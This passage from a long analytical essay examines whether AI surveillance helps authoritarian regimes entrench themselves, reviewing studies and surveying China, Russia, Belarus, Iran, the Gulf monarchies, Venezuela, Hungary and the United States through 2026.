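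This could create a feedback loop in which unrest leads to police contracts, the contracts help firms develop better AI, and better AI helps the police suppress unrest. It resembles what MacAskill calls lock-in escape velocity. The study provides evidence for each link, but doesn't show that the loop continues indefinitely. Each new generation of cameras may add less than the one before, and Beraja and colleagues accept that other features of autocracy, such as the risk that the state will seize a successful company, could outweigh the gains.

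The contracts also roughly tripled the likelihood that a firm would begin to export. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), by the same economists, found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to buy surveillance AI from China, especially in years of domestic unrest. It found no similar bias in AI imports from the United States. The purchases coincided with a decline in the buyers' political institutions, but the technology may not have caused the decline, since a government that has already decided to crack down has good reason to buy it.

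Foreign money can also help a regime control its internet infrastructure. Garbe, Maerz and Freyburg argue in *Authoritarian collaboration and repression in the digital age* that investment from other autocracies lets rulers expand internet access while still using the network for repression. States could therefore acquire tools they could not develop themselves, but they would then depend on the supplier.

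### Digital repression and regime survival

Frantz and colleagues tested directly whether digital repression helps regimes last. They measured it with expert ratings from V-Dem's Digital Society Project on six practices:

- censoring social media
- monitoring social media
- shutting down social media
- shutting down the internet
- filtering the internet
- running state-controlled alternatives to social media

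Only some of these practices use AI, and a government can shut down the internet without any.

When a regime's digital repression score rose by one point, slightly more than a standard deviation, the chance of at least one protest the next year fell by 4 to 6 percentage points, from an average of 58%. Torture and political killings rose along with digital repression. Frantz and colleagues suggest that surveillance helps governments decide whom to target, so it adds to violence rather than replacing it.

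The results on survival are much weaker. Frantz and colleagues compared regimes with one another and found that those scoring one point higher had a yearly chance of collapse 1.3 percentage points lower, against an average of 3.7%. If that effect were real and lasting, it would raise the chance of surviving 50 years from about 15% to about 30%. But the result was not statistically significant under two other standard methods.

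The comparison also cannot separate cause from effect. Durable regimes may buy more technology. They have had time to build strong police forces and can make long-term investments, and those strengths might have kept them in power anyway. To reduce this problem, Frantz and colleagues also compared each regime with itself over time. When a regime increased its digital repression, its chance of collapse changed only slightly, and the change was not statistically significant.

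Digital repression may still have an effect. Only 41 regimes collapsed between 2001 and 2017, too few to detect a modest change in the hazard rate. The findings on protest also imply that the change would be small. Protest falls by 4 to 6 percentage points from 58%, a reduction of at most about a tenth. If protests cause 23% of collapses, and a tenth fewer protests means a tenth fewer of those collapses, a hazard rate of 3.7% would fall only to about 3.6%.

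A similar calculation shows that if AI prevented every collapse caused by protest and affected nothing else, a regime would still have about a 2.8% chance of losing power each year, and less than a one-in-four chance of lasting 50 years. This probably understates AI's effect, because protests also lead to elections and elite splits that bring regimes down. Even so, to produce lock-in, AI would have to block several ways of losing power at once to bring the yearly risk close to zero.

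There is little sign so far that authoritarian regimes are lasting longer. An average of 3.7% of them ended each year from 2001 to 2017, compared with 4.9% from 1946 to 2010, but the later figure leaves out regimes that foreign invaders removed. It is also based on only 41 endings, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 2.7% to 5%. Any real decline could have causes other than AI, such as coups becoming rarer.

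The study also ends before many governments adopted AI surveillance widely. *Digital Repression Index (updated 2024 data)* (Feldstein, 2025) covers 2005 to 2024, so researchers could repeat the test with more recent years. They would still have to account for differences in how governments use technology. Daminov, who compared 83 non-democratic regimes, notes that some technologically advanced autocracies rarely use covert repression, while some less advanced ones use it much more.

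### The same features in six countries

Some of the tools that autocrats use also exist in democracies. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, a study from June 2026, compared six AI systems through ten stages, from the original idea to current use:

| System | Country |
|---|---|
| Flock Safety licence-plate readers | United States |
| Live facial recognition vans | United Kingdom |
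| SlimmeCheck | Netherlands |
| Lavender | Israel |
| Integrated Joint Operations Platform | China |
| Sfera | Russia |

Sania and colleagues found that similar features enable authoritarian practices in autocracies and democracies, though in different combinations. They had expected these features to differ sharply between types of regime. Governments reused administrative data for policing, the law had gaps and did not deter misuse, and staff ignored rules meant to keep humans in charge. Some systems also recorded traits that could identify members of vulnerable groups. Abuse did not require central control. When many agencies and companies shared a system, each could avoid responsibility.

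These findings are more relevant to how authoritarian rule could begin than to how long it lasts. An elected leader who wanted to escape democratic limits might find much of the equipment already in place. The study could not measure whether any of the six systems kept a government in power. It relied on public documents about often secretive programmes, and it covered only systems with enough information available in English.

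### How AI can fail a ruler

AI could also make autocrats more confident without making them better informed. People who fear punishment hide what they think, officials who fear blame report good news to their superiors, and censorship removes much of the remaining criticism. An AI system trained on such records may overestimate how content people are. In *Spirals of Delusion* (2022), the political scientists Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace argue that AI could reinforce a dictator's mistaken beliefs in this way, because autocracies lack the free press and open criticism that would correct those beliefs.

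The political scientist Eddie Yang tested part of this argument on Chinese censorship data in *The Digital Dictator's Dilemma*. He found that AI censored less accurately when earlier censorship and repression had distorted its training data. The loss of accuracy was larger during crises, when people started to say what they really thought and the government most needed an accurate system. But he also found that data from freer countries could improve the AI's performance.

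Rulers have other ways to reduce the data problem. Frantz and colleagues cite research showing that China often leaves posts about local corruption online, which lets the leadership monitor its officials. Cameras and payment records also capture what people do, which is harder to hide than what they think. The problem is therefore more serious for a government trying to judge its popularity than for police trying to find a particular person.

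People who will organise a revolt are also hard to identify because there are so few of them. Suppose 1,000 of a country's 10 million adults are organising against the government. A system that identifies 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would produce 900 correct names and about 100,000 wrong ones. The police could not investigate them all, and mass arrests of innocent people might provoke the revolt that the government wanted to prevent. Better AI could make the list much more useful to the government by reducing false alarms. If the system wrongly flagged only one in 10,000 of the other adults, nearly half of the names would be correct.

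AI also gives citizens tools. Page describes an experiment with around 3,000 people in which researching political questions with AI improved people's ability to tell true claims from false ones about as much as ordinary internet searches did. He also describes a 2016 Brazilian project that used software called Rosie to find suspicious expense claims by members of parliament. Rosie depended on access to the politicians' claims and on activists who could publish the results, and many autocracies permit neither. Page says the hopeful scenario depends on AI that serves each user's interests.

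An autocratic government can block foreign AI services and require domestic ones to avoid forbidden subjects. It has less control over open-weight models, which people can download and run on their own computers without sending questions to a company. Such models could help dissidents write and translate texts and check official claims, but they would not protect anyone the police had already identified.

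## Early signs in established autocracies

Elections and courts cannot remove the rulers of China, Russia, Belarus, Iran or the Gulf monarchies, so these regimes are partially locked in. Venezuela's regime was too until January 2026, when American forces captured President Nicolás Maduro. Its future is now unsettled. But most of this entrenchment predates AI surveillance, and there is no good evidence that AI has made any of these regimes last longer.

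There is also no reliable measure of how much established autocracies' digital control depends on AI. A rough test is to ask which tools would stop working without it. Internet shutdowns, website blocks and arrests for posts would continue, but searching the footage of a million cameras for one face is practical only with AI.

Scores for internet freedom mostly reflect the simpler kind of control. *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet* (2026), the latest yearly survey by the American non-profit Freedom House, places China, Iran and Myanmar among the world's worst environments for internet freedom. Each scored 9 out of 100, according to Bianet's *Türkiye internet özgürlüğünde Avrupa’nın son sırasında* (2026). The scores are based on less research than they used to be. Hendrix and Jahangir (2026), in *Age Checks, AI Regulation and Censorship Put Internet Freedom Under Pressure*, report that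 Freedom House lost much of its US government funding and now consults independent experts on only some of the countries it covers.

### China

The Communist Party has ruled China since 1949. The state has hundreds of millions of cameras, and people must link their phone numbers and online accounts to their real identities. In July 2025 the government added a national internet ID, which it describes as voluntary. The Great Firewall blocks many foreign websites.

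In China, more of this control depends on AI than in any other country discussed here. Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, describes how AI can help platforms detect coded language and catch posts before they spread widely. Chinese law also requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and in tests, the major Chinese language models systematically limited what they said about subjects such as Tiananmen and Xi Jinping.

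Language models can also do some of the work of intelligence staff. The AI company Anthropic disclosed that suspected Chinese state-linked operators used its Claude models between December 2025 and August 2026 to compile dossiers on Catholic cardinals, Tibetan organisations and Falun Gong practitioners, and to write daily situation reports, according to a summary by the advocacy group Human Rights in China (HRIC, 2026). This suggests that AI is saving Chinese agencies labour, but not that it has made the party safer. The operators also relied on an American product whose maker could cut them off.

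Much of the control still depends on people. In October 2026, before a meeting of the party leadership, universities in several Chinese provinces tried to stop students from using virtual private networks (VPNs), which get around the Great Firewall. They held compulsory meetings, had students sign pledges and told them to report one another, according to IANS's *Internet censorship deepens in China as universities tighten surveillance of students* (2026). Students who disobeyed risked losing their scholarships.

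The last challenge to the party's rule itself came in 1989, when the army killed hundreds or perhaps thousands of people to end the Tiananmen protests. The most serious challenge since then was to the government's zero-Covid policy, in November 2022. It followed a fire that killed ten people in an apartment block in Urumqi, the capital of Xinjiang. Many people believed that lockdown barriers had trapped the residents, which officials denied, and protests spread to cities and universities across the country. Protesters held up blank sheets of paper, and some called on Xi to resign. Police searched phones for banned apps and used phone data to trace some protesters. On 7 December, less than two weeks after the fire, the government dropped most of its Covid restrictions.

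China also had other reasons to end its zero-COVID policy. The Omicron variant was spreading too fast for lockdowns to contain, and local governments were struggling to pay for mass testing. Still, a government with very extensive surveillance faced protests in many cities at once and changed course soon afterwards. The party's hold on power did not weaken, and it may even have benefited from dropping the policy, which removed the protesters' main grievance. Civicus Monitor's *China*, a 2026 update on civil liberties, reports that protests still happen but the authorities quickly repress them.

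No ordinary means can remove the Chinese Communist Party, so change is most likely to come through succession. Xi Jinping is 73 and has no obvious successor. He abolished the two-term limit on the presidency in 2018. In October 2025 the party expelled nine senior military officers, including one of the two vice-chairmen of the commission that runs the armed forces. The purge shows that Xi can remove powerful men, but also that he distrusts some of those he promoted.

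### Amodei's claim

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that AI could make Chinese authoritarianism far more complete. In his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, published on 26 January 2026, he claims that China has the clearest path of any country to an "AI-enabled totalitarian nightmare" because it is autocratic, already runs a high-tech surveillance state and is second only to the United States in AI. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommends the essay more for its remedies than for its warnings.

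Amodei has a commercial interest in this argument because Anthropic competes with Chinese developers. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* describes him as one of the most vocal advocates of US controls on chip exports to China, which would hold those developers back. He also writes as an American who wants democracies to stay ahead. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* notes that his company had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon at the time, and that critics accuse it of stoking fear to limit competition. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* points out that Amodei expects the Chinese people to suffer most from AI repression, and calls this a strange reason to help build American weapons. These criticisms don't make his claim wrong, and he also wants absolute bans on domestic mass surveillance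 and propaganda in democracies.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who studies Chinese AI, disputes Anthropic's claim, in a policy paper, that there is only a limited time to set the terms of competition with China. In *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, published in his newsletter ChinAI, he replies that this assumes AI will have its main effects soon. If those effects take more than a decade, he argues, export controls look worse, because China would have time to develop its own advanced chips and a supply chain that the United States could not cut. Someone could accept this objection about timing and policy and still fear AI-enabled repression.

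Amodei's view conflicts more directly with that of Minxin Pei, a political scientist who specialises in China. In *The Sentinel State* (2024), Pei argues that Chinese surveillance depends mainly on the party's organisation and its people, including informants who he estimates make up about 1% of the population. If he is right, other governments could not copy China's system just by buying its cameras, and China still needs a great many willing people to run it. Language models may weaken this argument as they take over more of the reading and reporting.

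Amodei's claim is reasonable as a comparison between countries, because no other autocracy combines such a strong party organisation with such a strong AI industry. But it doesn't show how far along that path China is.

### Xinjiang

Control is much tighter in Xinjiang, the north-western region where most of China's Uyghurs live. From 2017 the authorities detained perhaps a million or more people in camps, mostly Uyghurs and other Muslims. Police put face scanners at checkpoints and gathered residents' DNA and iris scans. The Integrated Joint Operations Platform combined these and other records and flagged people for officers to investigate. Human Rights Watch examined the platform's phone app in 2019 and found that using too much electricity or avoiding the neighbours could lead police to investigate someone.

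AI probably matters more in Xinjiang than anywhere else in China, but its effect is impossible to isolate. The government built the camps and new police stations, and sent officials to stay in Uyghur homes, at about the same time as it introduced the software. A government willing to detain so many people could also have crushed most opposition with much cruder tools.

The last serious unrest directed at Chinese rule was in July 2009, when riots between Uyghurs and Han Chinese in Urumqi killed 197 people by the official count. The government cut off most of Xinjiang's internet access for ten months. The protests of November 2022 also began in Urumqi, and the city eased its lockdown the next day. Many of those marchers appear to have been Han Chinese, who have less to fear from the police than Uyghurs do.

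The people of Xinjiang have no way to reverse the system themselves. Change would have to come from Beijing, through a new policy or a new regime, and the current leadership is moving the other way. Civicus Monitor reports that an "ethnic unity" law took effect on 1 July 2026 despite warnings from the United Nations and human rights groups. Outside researchers can rarely work freely in the region, so it is hard to know how much surveillance has changed since the mass detentions. Even after a change of policy, a later government could not easily restore the Uyghur language if enough children grow up without learning it.

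### Russia and Belarus

Vladimir Putin has led Russia since 2000, and his government has recently focused on controlling internet access. A February 2026 law allows the Federal Security Service (FSB) to make providers cut off customers on the basis of a presidential decree alone, according to Voice of America's *Freedom House* (2026). Mobile internet has failed repeatedly across whole regions, including Moscow and St Petersburg. Officials often justify the outages as a defence against Ukrainian drones. The state has also restricted WhatsApp and Telegram, and it promotes its own messaging service, Max, which sellers have had to install on new phones since September 2025.

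Freedom House reports that Putin has tightened control over internet providers so that approved websites keep working during a shutdown. This could make resistance harder. A complete shutdown stops card payments and deliveries as well as protests, which gives a government a reason to end it. If banks and shops stay online, the government can keep a shutdown going much longer.

Russian police use AI to recognise faces, especially in the Moscow metro, where it has helped them detain activists. But these cameras were little use against the last serious challenge to Putin. On 24 June 2023, Wagner, a mercenary force that the state had armed and paid, seized a military headquarters in Rostov-on-Don and sent a column to within about 200 km of Moscow. Few soldiers tried to stop it. Wagner's leader, Yevgeny Prigozhin, turned back after Alexander Lukashenko of Belarus brokered a deal. Prigozhin died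 in a plane crash two months later.

Russians cannot remove Putin through elections. In 2024 officials barred the main anti-war candidate and then announced that Putin had won 87% of the vote. The constitution, which he amended in 2020, allows him to stay in office until 2036, when he would be 83. If he died sooner, the prime minister would become acting president and an election would follow within three months. That election would probably not be free, but rival groups within the elite would have to agree on a candidate, and they might fail.

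Lukashenko has been president of Belarus since 1994, and Nord and colleagues class the country as Eastern Europe's only closed autocracy. The last serious challenge to his rule was the 2020 protests, when Russia supported him with a $1.5 billion loan and an offer of police reinforcements. Belarusian police have face-recognition software, but loyal security forces, arrests and Russian help are enough to explain why he stayed in power.

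Lukashenko is 72 and has prepared for succession. Since 2024 he has chaired the All-Belarusian People's Assembly, which can remove a president, so he could leave the presidency and still control his successor. But he depends on Moscow's support, which a new Russian leader might withdraw. A succession in Russia is therefore also one of the likelier routes to change in Belarus.

### Iran

None of the regimes discussed here has had a harder year than Iran's. In January 2026 the authorities violently put down nationwide protests and imposed a near-total internet shutdown for 20 days, according to VPNLab.io's *Freedom on the Net 2026* (2026). On 28 February, American and Israeli strikes killed Ali Khamenei, who had been supreme leader since 1989. The government then shut down the internet for about 88 days, the longest nationwide shutdown Freedom House has recorded. The two shutdowns covered about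 108 of the first 151 days of the year. The authorities also rebuilt internet services so that only a privileged few could reach global platforms.

These are blunt tools that need little or no AI. Iran does use cameras to find women who break the headscarf law, and United Nations investigators reported in 2025 that the authorities were using drones and face recognition to enforce it. Yet women increasingly ignore the law. Hindustan Times' *Iran is functioning without a supreme leader*, an account of life there after the war, notes that even the daughters of some officials now leave their hair uncovered. When very many people break a rule, identifying them does not help the state much unless it is willing to punish them all.

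Mojtaba Khamenei, the late leader's son, formally governs Iran. The Assembly of Experts, a body of clerics, chose him on 8 March (ABP Live, *Who Controls Iran After Khamenei?*, 2026). He has not appeared in public since. In July he missed the main ceremonies of his father's funeral and did not even send a written message (Hafezi and McDowall, *How the absence of Iran's new supreme leader is becoming a liability*, 2026). Officials attribute his absence to security concerns and insist he is in charge. Written messages have appeared in his name, most recently on 26 November.

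In practice, six members of Iran's Supreme National Security Council seem to make the main decisions. Two of them, President Masoud Pezeshkian and Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi, are civilians. The other four, including the council's secretary, Mohsen Rezaei, and the commander of the Revolutionary Guards, Ahmad Vahidi, come from the armed forces. Sanam Vakil of the think-tank Chatham House told the Hindustan Times that there is now no clear final arbiter.

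Outlook India's *Who Runs Iran As Mojtaba Khamenei Continues To Rule From The Shadows?* explains that, legally, the council's decisions still take effect only when the supreme leader confirms them. If he can't do his job, the Assembly of Experts can declare this, and a temporary council of the president, the head of the judiciary and a senior cleric would take over. Nobody has announced such a step. Anyone who controls access to Mojtaba may have a good deal of his power, and Pezeshkian has complained of difficulty in communicating with him.

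The regime has therefore survived an uprising, a war and the violent death of its leader, although none of these is an ordinary way to reverse a regime. Iranians still vote for a president, but a council of clerics and jurists decides who may stand. Change is more likely to come from inside the leadership. If generals now make the decisions clerics used to make, Iran may already be partway to a different regime by Geddes and colleagues' definition, though the new regime would probably still be authoritarian.

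### The Gulf monarchies

V-Dem classes all six Gulf monarchies as closed autocracies: Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Qatar, Kuwait, Bahrain and Oman. They are rentier states of the kind Kulveit and colleagues describe, and many of their citizens work for the government. In Qatar and the UAE, almost nine in ten residents are foreigners, whom the authorities can deport.

Digital control takes different forms across the Gulf states, and of those described here, only face recognition clearly depends on AI. Dubai's police use it across a large camera network, and residents of the UAE need a digital identity for many services. Researchers have linked several Gulf governments to Pegasus, Israeli spyware that can read a phone's messages and switch on its microphone. Saudi courts have sentenced people to decades in prison for social media posts.

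The most serious recent test came in Bahrain in 2011, when protesters occupied a central roundabout in the capital for weeks. Saudi and Emirati forces entered the country to support the monarchy, and Bahraini forces cleared the roundabout two days later. Opponents have not challenged the Saudi or Emirati rulers on that scale in recent decades.

Kuwait has moved towards lock-in without AI. Its parliament could question ministers and force them out until May 2024, when the emir dissolved it and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years. If he restores parliament on time, Kuwaitis will regain a limited check on the government, but they still won't be able to vote out the ruling family.

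The ruling families of Oman, Kuwait and the UAE have all handed power to a new ruler since 2020 without a crisis. In Saudi Arabia, Mohammed bin Salman pushed aside an older cousin to become crown prince in 2017 and detained other powerful relatives. He is 41 and could dominate the country for decades. The remaining routes to change are reform from above, a split in a ruling family or a long fall in oil income.

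### Venezuela

Venezuela's July 2024 presidential election was the clearest recent test of whether an election could remove an authoritarian government. The opposition collected tally sheets from more than 80% of the voting machines that showed its candidate, Edmundo González, winning by about two to one. The electoral council declared President Nicolás Maduro the winner and never published the detailed results. The government arrested about 2,000 people, blocked the social network X and the messaging app Signal, and encouraged supporters to report protesters through a phone app called VenApp. It also used a national identity card to distribute food and benefits. AI was not essential to any of this. The government stayed in power because it controlled the courts, the electoral council and the army.

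American forces captured Maduro on 3 January 2026, and his vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, became acting president and still governs. la diaria's *Delcy Rodríguez dijo que “habrá elecciones” en Venezuela* (2026) notes that she once headed the Constituent Assembly, which took over powers from the elected legislature in 2017. She now presents her past as an advantage, arguing that only someone who knows the state well can bring both sides together.

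On 29 October Rodríguez promised elections under a new electoral authority but set no date, according to MercoPress' *Soy la persona adecuada* (2026). Her government has been negotiating with the opposition since August. Under the plan Washington supports, Venezuela would first replace its supreme court and electoral council. El Heraldo's *Delcy Rodríguez promete elecciones en Venezuela y una autoridad electoral "renovada"* reports that Rodríguez would then declare the presidency vacant, opening a six-month period for calling elections. The opposition leader María Corina Machado, who returned in October after almost ten months abroad, wants a presidential election in 2027 and rejects the government's plan to hold regional elections first.

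Venezuela has a new leader, but Maduro's former allies still run the state, so Machado's claim that the transition is irreversible is premature. Rodríguez has not ruled out standing for election herself, and answered "I don't know" when The New Yorker asked her (Mann, 2026, *Venezuela's Leader Leaves Her Candidacy Open*). The transition also depends heavily on American pressure, which could weaken or change direction. Two days before Rodríguez's speech, Donald Trump suggested that Venezuela should become the 51st US state.

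Foreign militaries removed Maduro and Ali Khamenei from power within two months of each other. Their control over their own populations did not protect them, and in both countries the people around them kept the state running.

### Regimes that were durable before AI

Today's established autocracies had already lasted many years when police forces began to buy modern face recognition in large quantities, around 2015, so their long rule cannot be evidence of what AI does. By then the Chinese Communist Party had ruled for 66 years, Iran's Islamic Republic for 36 and Lukashenko of Belarus for 21. Putin and the movement Hugo Chávez founded in Venezuela had each held power for about 15 years, and the Gulf's ruling families for far longer.

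All eleven regimes, five republics and six monarchies, lasted from 2016 to the end of 2025. At the average hazard rate of 3.7% a year, we would expect three or four to have fallen, but the comparison is biased because the list contains only regimes that were still in power. A list of established autocracies made in 2016 would also have included Omar al-Bashir's in Sudan, which fell in 2019, and the Assads' in Syria, which fell in 2024. Monarchies and party-run states also fall less often than average, with or without AI.

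*AI-tocracy* found that AI reduced local unrest in China, the only one of these cases where an effect of AI has been measured.

Digital control can also weaken after a regime falls. Bangladesh's internet freedom score has risen from 40 to 50 in the two years since the uprising against Sheikh Hasina, according to Prothom Alo's *ইন্টারনেট স্বাধীনতায় বাংলাদেশের উন্নতি, গণমাধ্যম নিয়ে উদ্বেগ* (2026), and the country has had its first full year since 2016 without an internet shutdown. The interim government still used some of its predecessor's repressive methods, so new rulers may be tempted to keep the tools they inherit.

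The confidence levels below are judgements about whether ordinary means can still remove the rulers. They are not probabilities that a regime will survive.

| Case | Regime type | Digital tools | Last serious test | Remaining route to reversal | Verdict and confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Closed autocracy, party-run | Cameras, identity checks, censorship; large AI share | 1989 for party rule; 2022 for a policy, which the government dropped | Succession, elite split | Partial lock-in; high |
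| Xinjiang | Region under Chinese party rule | Checkpoints, biometrics, predictive policing; large AI share | 2009 riots, which the state suppressed | Decision or regime change in Beijing | Partial lock-in; high |
| Russia | Electoral autocracy | Shutdowns, approved sites, state messenger, some face recognition; small AI share | Wagner mutiny of 2023, which ended in a deal | Succession, elite split | Partial lock-in; high |
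| Belarus | Closed autocracy | Shutdowns, some face recognition; small AI share | 2020 protests, which the state suppressed | Succession, loss of Russian support | Partial lock-in; high |
| Iran | Electoral autocracy, close to closed | Long shutdowns, tiered access, some face recognition; small AI share | Protests and war of 2026, which the regime survived | Split or reform within the new leadership | Partial lock-in; medium |
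| Gulf monarchies | Closed autocracies | Cameras, digital identity, spyware; moderate AI share in the UAE, less clear elsewhere | Bahrain in 2011, which the monarchy survived with foreign help | Reform from above, family split | Partial lock-in; high, but medium for Kuwait |
| Venezuela | Electoral autocracy in 2025, now in a disputed transition | Blocked platforms, identity card, reporting app; small AI share | 2024 election, whose result the government ignored; US capture of Maduro in 2026 | Negotiated elections | Partial lock-in until January 2026, now undecided; low |

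## Early signs in democracies and mixed regimes

Voters can still remove a government that has spent years changing the rules in its own favour. Hungarians did so on 12 April 2026, ending Viktor Orbán's 16 years in power. On 3 November, American voters took both houses of Congress away from Donald Trump's party. Elections are much less likely to change the government in Uganda, where one president has ruled for 40 years, and perhaps in El Salvador, where the president's party controls the courts and has abolished term limits. In all these countries, control of courts, the media and election rules has done far more than AI to keep governments in office.

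V-Dem's latest data end in 2025, so they predate both the Hungarian and the American votes. They still list Hungary as an electoral autocracy.

### How Fidesz entrenched itself in Hungary

Orbán's party, Fidesz, won 53% of the vote in 2010 and 68% of the seats, according to CIVICUS Lens' *Hungary's new opportunity for democracy*. Two-thirds of the seats is enough to change Hungary's constitution, and Fidesz used its majority to write a new one. Fidesz also added four judges to the Constitutional Court, took control of nominations and narrowed the court's powers. It put many policies into laws that a later government could change only with its own two-thirds majority.

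Fidesz then rewrote the election rules. It cut parliament from 386 seats to 199, drew the boundaries of the 106 single-member districts itself, and gave a bonus to parties that won districts by wide margins. In 2014 and 2018 it won two-thirds of the seats with less than half the vote.

The public broadcaster became a government mouthpiece, and Orbán's allies bought up private media. In 2018 they donated more than 400 outlets to a single foundation. State contracts and European Union (EU) funds went to loyal businessmen. *How Péter Magyar Defeated Viktor Orbán* (Ésik, 2026) describes how, in the countryside, local party bosses had great power over public-works jobs and the party kept lists of its loyal voters in each area.

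Little of this needed advanced technology. The government hacked opponents' phones with Pegasus spyware, and a former police captain said the domestic intelligence service had tried to recruit informants inside the main opposition party. To hide the operation, he said, the service had the police's child-pornography unit investigate two of the party's IT specialists. Fidesz also used AI-generated videos in its 2026 campaign, but it lost the election.

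### Why Orbán lost

In April 2026, Hungary's opposition party Tisza won 141 of the 199 seats in parliament with 53% of the list vote. Turnout was 79%, and Orbán conceded the same night.

Chatham House's *Hungary election* (2026) argues that even well-entrenched systems can be reversed when they stop providing material benefits. Hungary had suffered the EU's highest inflation, and its economy was barely growing. The EU had at one point suspended about $32 billion in funds over rule-of-law concerns. It later released some of the money, apparently in exchange for Hungary's consent to aid for Ukraine.

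The less hopeful reading is that Orbán lost to an unusual challenger. Péter Magyar, Tisza's leader, was a former Fidesz official who had been married to Orbán's justice minister. He broke with the party in February 2024 over a presidential pardon for a man convicted of covering up child abuse. Fidesz had beaten earlier opponents by portraying them as left-wing agents of Brussels, which was hard to do to a conservative from its own ranks. A broad opposition alliance had won only 35% of the vote in 2022. In 2026 most of the smaller opposition parties withdrew to avoid splitting the vote against Orbán.

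Ésik argues that Fidesz's operation for turning out voters reached its limit rather than breaking down, and that people who had rarely voted overwhelmed it. The vote totals only partly support this. About 700,000 more people voted than in 2022, but Fidesz also lost roughly 600,000 votes, a fifth of its support, so Tisza's result depended on both new voters and Fidesz's losses.

The election rules that Orbán had designed to magnify his own victories magnified Tisza's instead. Tisza would still have won a majority, with about 109 seats, if seats had been allocated in proportion to the list vote. But it would have fallen well short of the 133 needed to change the constitution, and much of what Fidesz had built would have been beyond its power to undo.

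Both readings are partly right. By the definition used here, Hungary was not partially locked in, because an ordinary election removed the government. But that took four elections over 12 years, starting with the first under Orbán's rules, and it might have taken longer with a weaker challenger. Orbán also chose to accept the result. According to CIVICUS Lens, this confirmed that Hungary had not yet become a regime like those of Belarus and Russia.

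### What Hungary has undone since

Magyar's government has moved fast, sometimes by methods that resemble Orbán's. In June parliament limited prime ministers to eight years in office, by a vote of 135 to 50 according to Nile Post's *Hungary's MPs block return of Orbán*. The limit counts terms since 1990, so it currently bars only Orbán, an objection raised in the pro-Fidesz newspaper Magyar Nemzet's *Magyar Péternek a jog csak a politika szolgálóleánya* (2026).

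A larger constitutional change, the seventeenth amendment, passed on 13 July by 139 votes to 6 while Fidesz boycotted the session (bne IntelliNews' *Hungarian MPs push through constitutional amendment removing President Tamas Sulyok* (2026)). Telex's *Hungarian president signs amendment to Fundamental Law ending his mandate* (2026) lists its main effects:

- It ended the term of President Tamás Sulyok, whom the Fidesz majority had elected in 2024.
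- It brought back a retirement age of 70 for constitutional judges, which removed the court's president, Péter Polt, and would soon remove several others.
- It limited members of parliament to 12 years.
- It set up an agency to recover state assets.

Magyar Nemzet reports that the 12-year limit will apply from the 2030 election and will exclude half of the current opposition members but nobody from Tisza. This is partly because Tisza's members are new to parliament, but the limit will still weaken the opposition.

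The government argues that it had no choice because the rules and officials that Fidesz left behind could block change even after a landslide, according to a summary by the Warsaw research centre OSW. Verfassungsblog's *The New Constitutional Amendment and the Removal of the President* (2026) defends Sulyok's removal as an exceptional and temporary measure, given his apparent partiality. Human Rights Watch's *Hungary rushed constitutional changes undermine rule of law* (2026) objects that the plans to remove him and Polt lacked due process. The public had five days to comment on the draft, although Hungarian law requires at least eight for ordinary bills, according to the Hungarian Helsinki Committee's *Opinion on the Draft Seventeenth Amendment to the Fundamental Law of Hungary* (2026). Fazekas, Kádár and Novoszádek argue in *Temporary fixes and long-term commitments* that some of the changes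 are necessary but others could set back the rule of law.

Sulyok signed the amendment on 18 July despite his objections. In August the Constitutional Court rejected challenges to this amendment and the previous one, holding that it could not review the substance of constitutional changes (Verfassungsblog (2026)). Parliament then elected András Baka as president. Fidesz's constitutional reforms had cut short Baka's own term as head of the Supreme Court in 2012, and the European Court of Human Rights later ruled that this had violated his rights.

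Much of what Fidesz put in place remains. Its appointees still worked at every level of government when Magyar took over. An investor briefing, GlobalSource Partners' *A second round in the power fight between Tisza and Fidesz*, described the chief prosecutor's office as still under Fidesz control during the summer. Orbán, who lost office in 2002 and returned in 2010, leads his party again. The Venice Commission, which advises European governments on constitutional law, should give its opinion in December on Sulyok's removal.

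Poland's experience suggests that all this would have been much harder without a two-thirds majority. The Law and Justice party lost power there in 2023, but Nord and colleagues report that its successors have struggled to undo parts of its legacy and that Poland was still less democratic in 2025 than in 2015. The danger in Hungary is that one party can change almost anything alone, as Fidesz could in 2010. Magyar has started work on a new constitution that he says will stop any party from seizing the state, and he plans a referendum for the summer of 2027 (Fakti's *Péter Magyar begins new Hungarian Constitution*). Whether the new constitution makes it easier for voters to remove Tisza will be a better guide to his intentions than the removal of Orbán's appointees.

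### V-Dem's verdict on the United States

In V-Dem's data, the United States was an electoral democracy rather than a liberal democracy in 2025, for the first time in more than 50 years. Its score on the liberal democracy index, which runs from 0 to 1, fell from 0.79 in 2023 to 0.57 in 2025. A decline of that size took more than four years under Hungary's Viktor Orbán and about a decade under India's Narendra Modi.

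The parts of the index fell by very different amounts:

| Component | Earlier score | 2025 score |
|---|---|---|
| Legislative constraints on the president | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| Freedom of expression | 0.94 | 0.73 |
| Civil rights and equality before the law | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| Judicial constraints on the president | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Freedom of association | 0.94 | 0.91 |

Nord and colleagues say legislative constraints fell by one-third, though these figures show a fall of 29%. They write that the Republican Congress let Trump cancel or redirect money it had voted for and rarely investigated his administration. He signed 225 executive orders in 2025, while Congress passed 49 laws, most of them minor. He also dismissed the independent inspectors general of at least 17 agencies.

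V-Dem's experts reassess the election scores only in election years, so the 2025 scores are unchanged and still describe the 2024 vote. The index may hold up or recover if the experts judge the 2026 elections fair, but it will fall further if they don't.

### Objections to the US finding

Little and Meng's doubts about expert ratings are especially relevant here. Many of V-Dem's experts are academics, and Trump has cut universities' funding and tried to change how they admit students and hire staff. That gives academics good reason to be alarmed, but also a personal stake in the rating. The dismissals and executive orders are documented facts, but experts have to judge how far these should lower a country's score.

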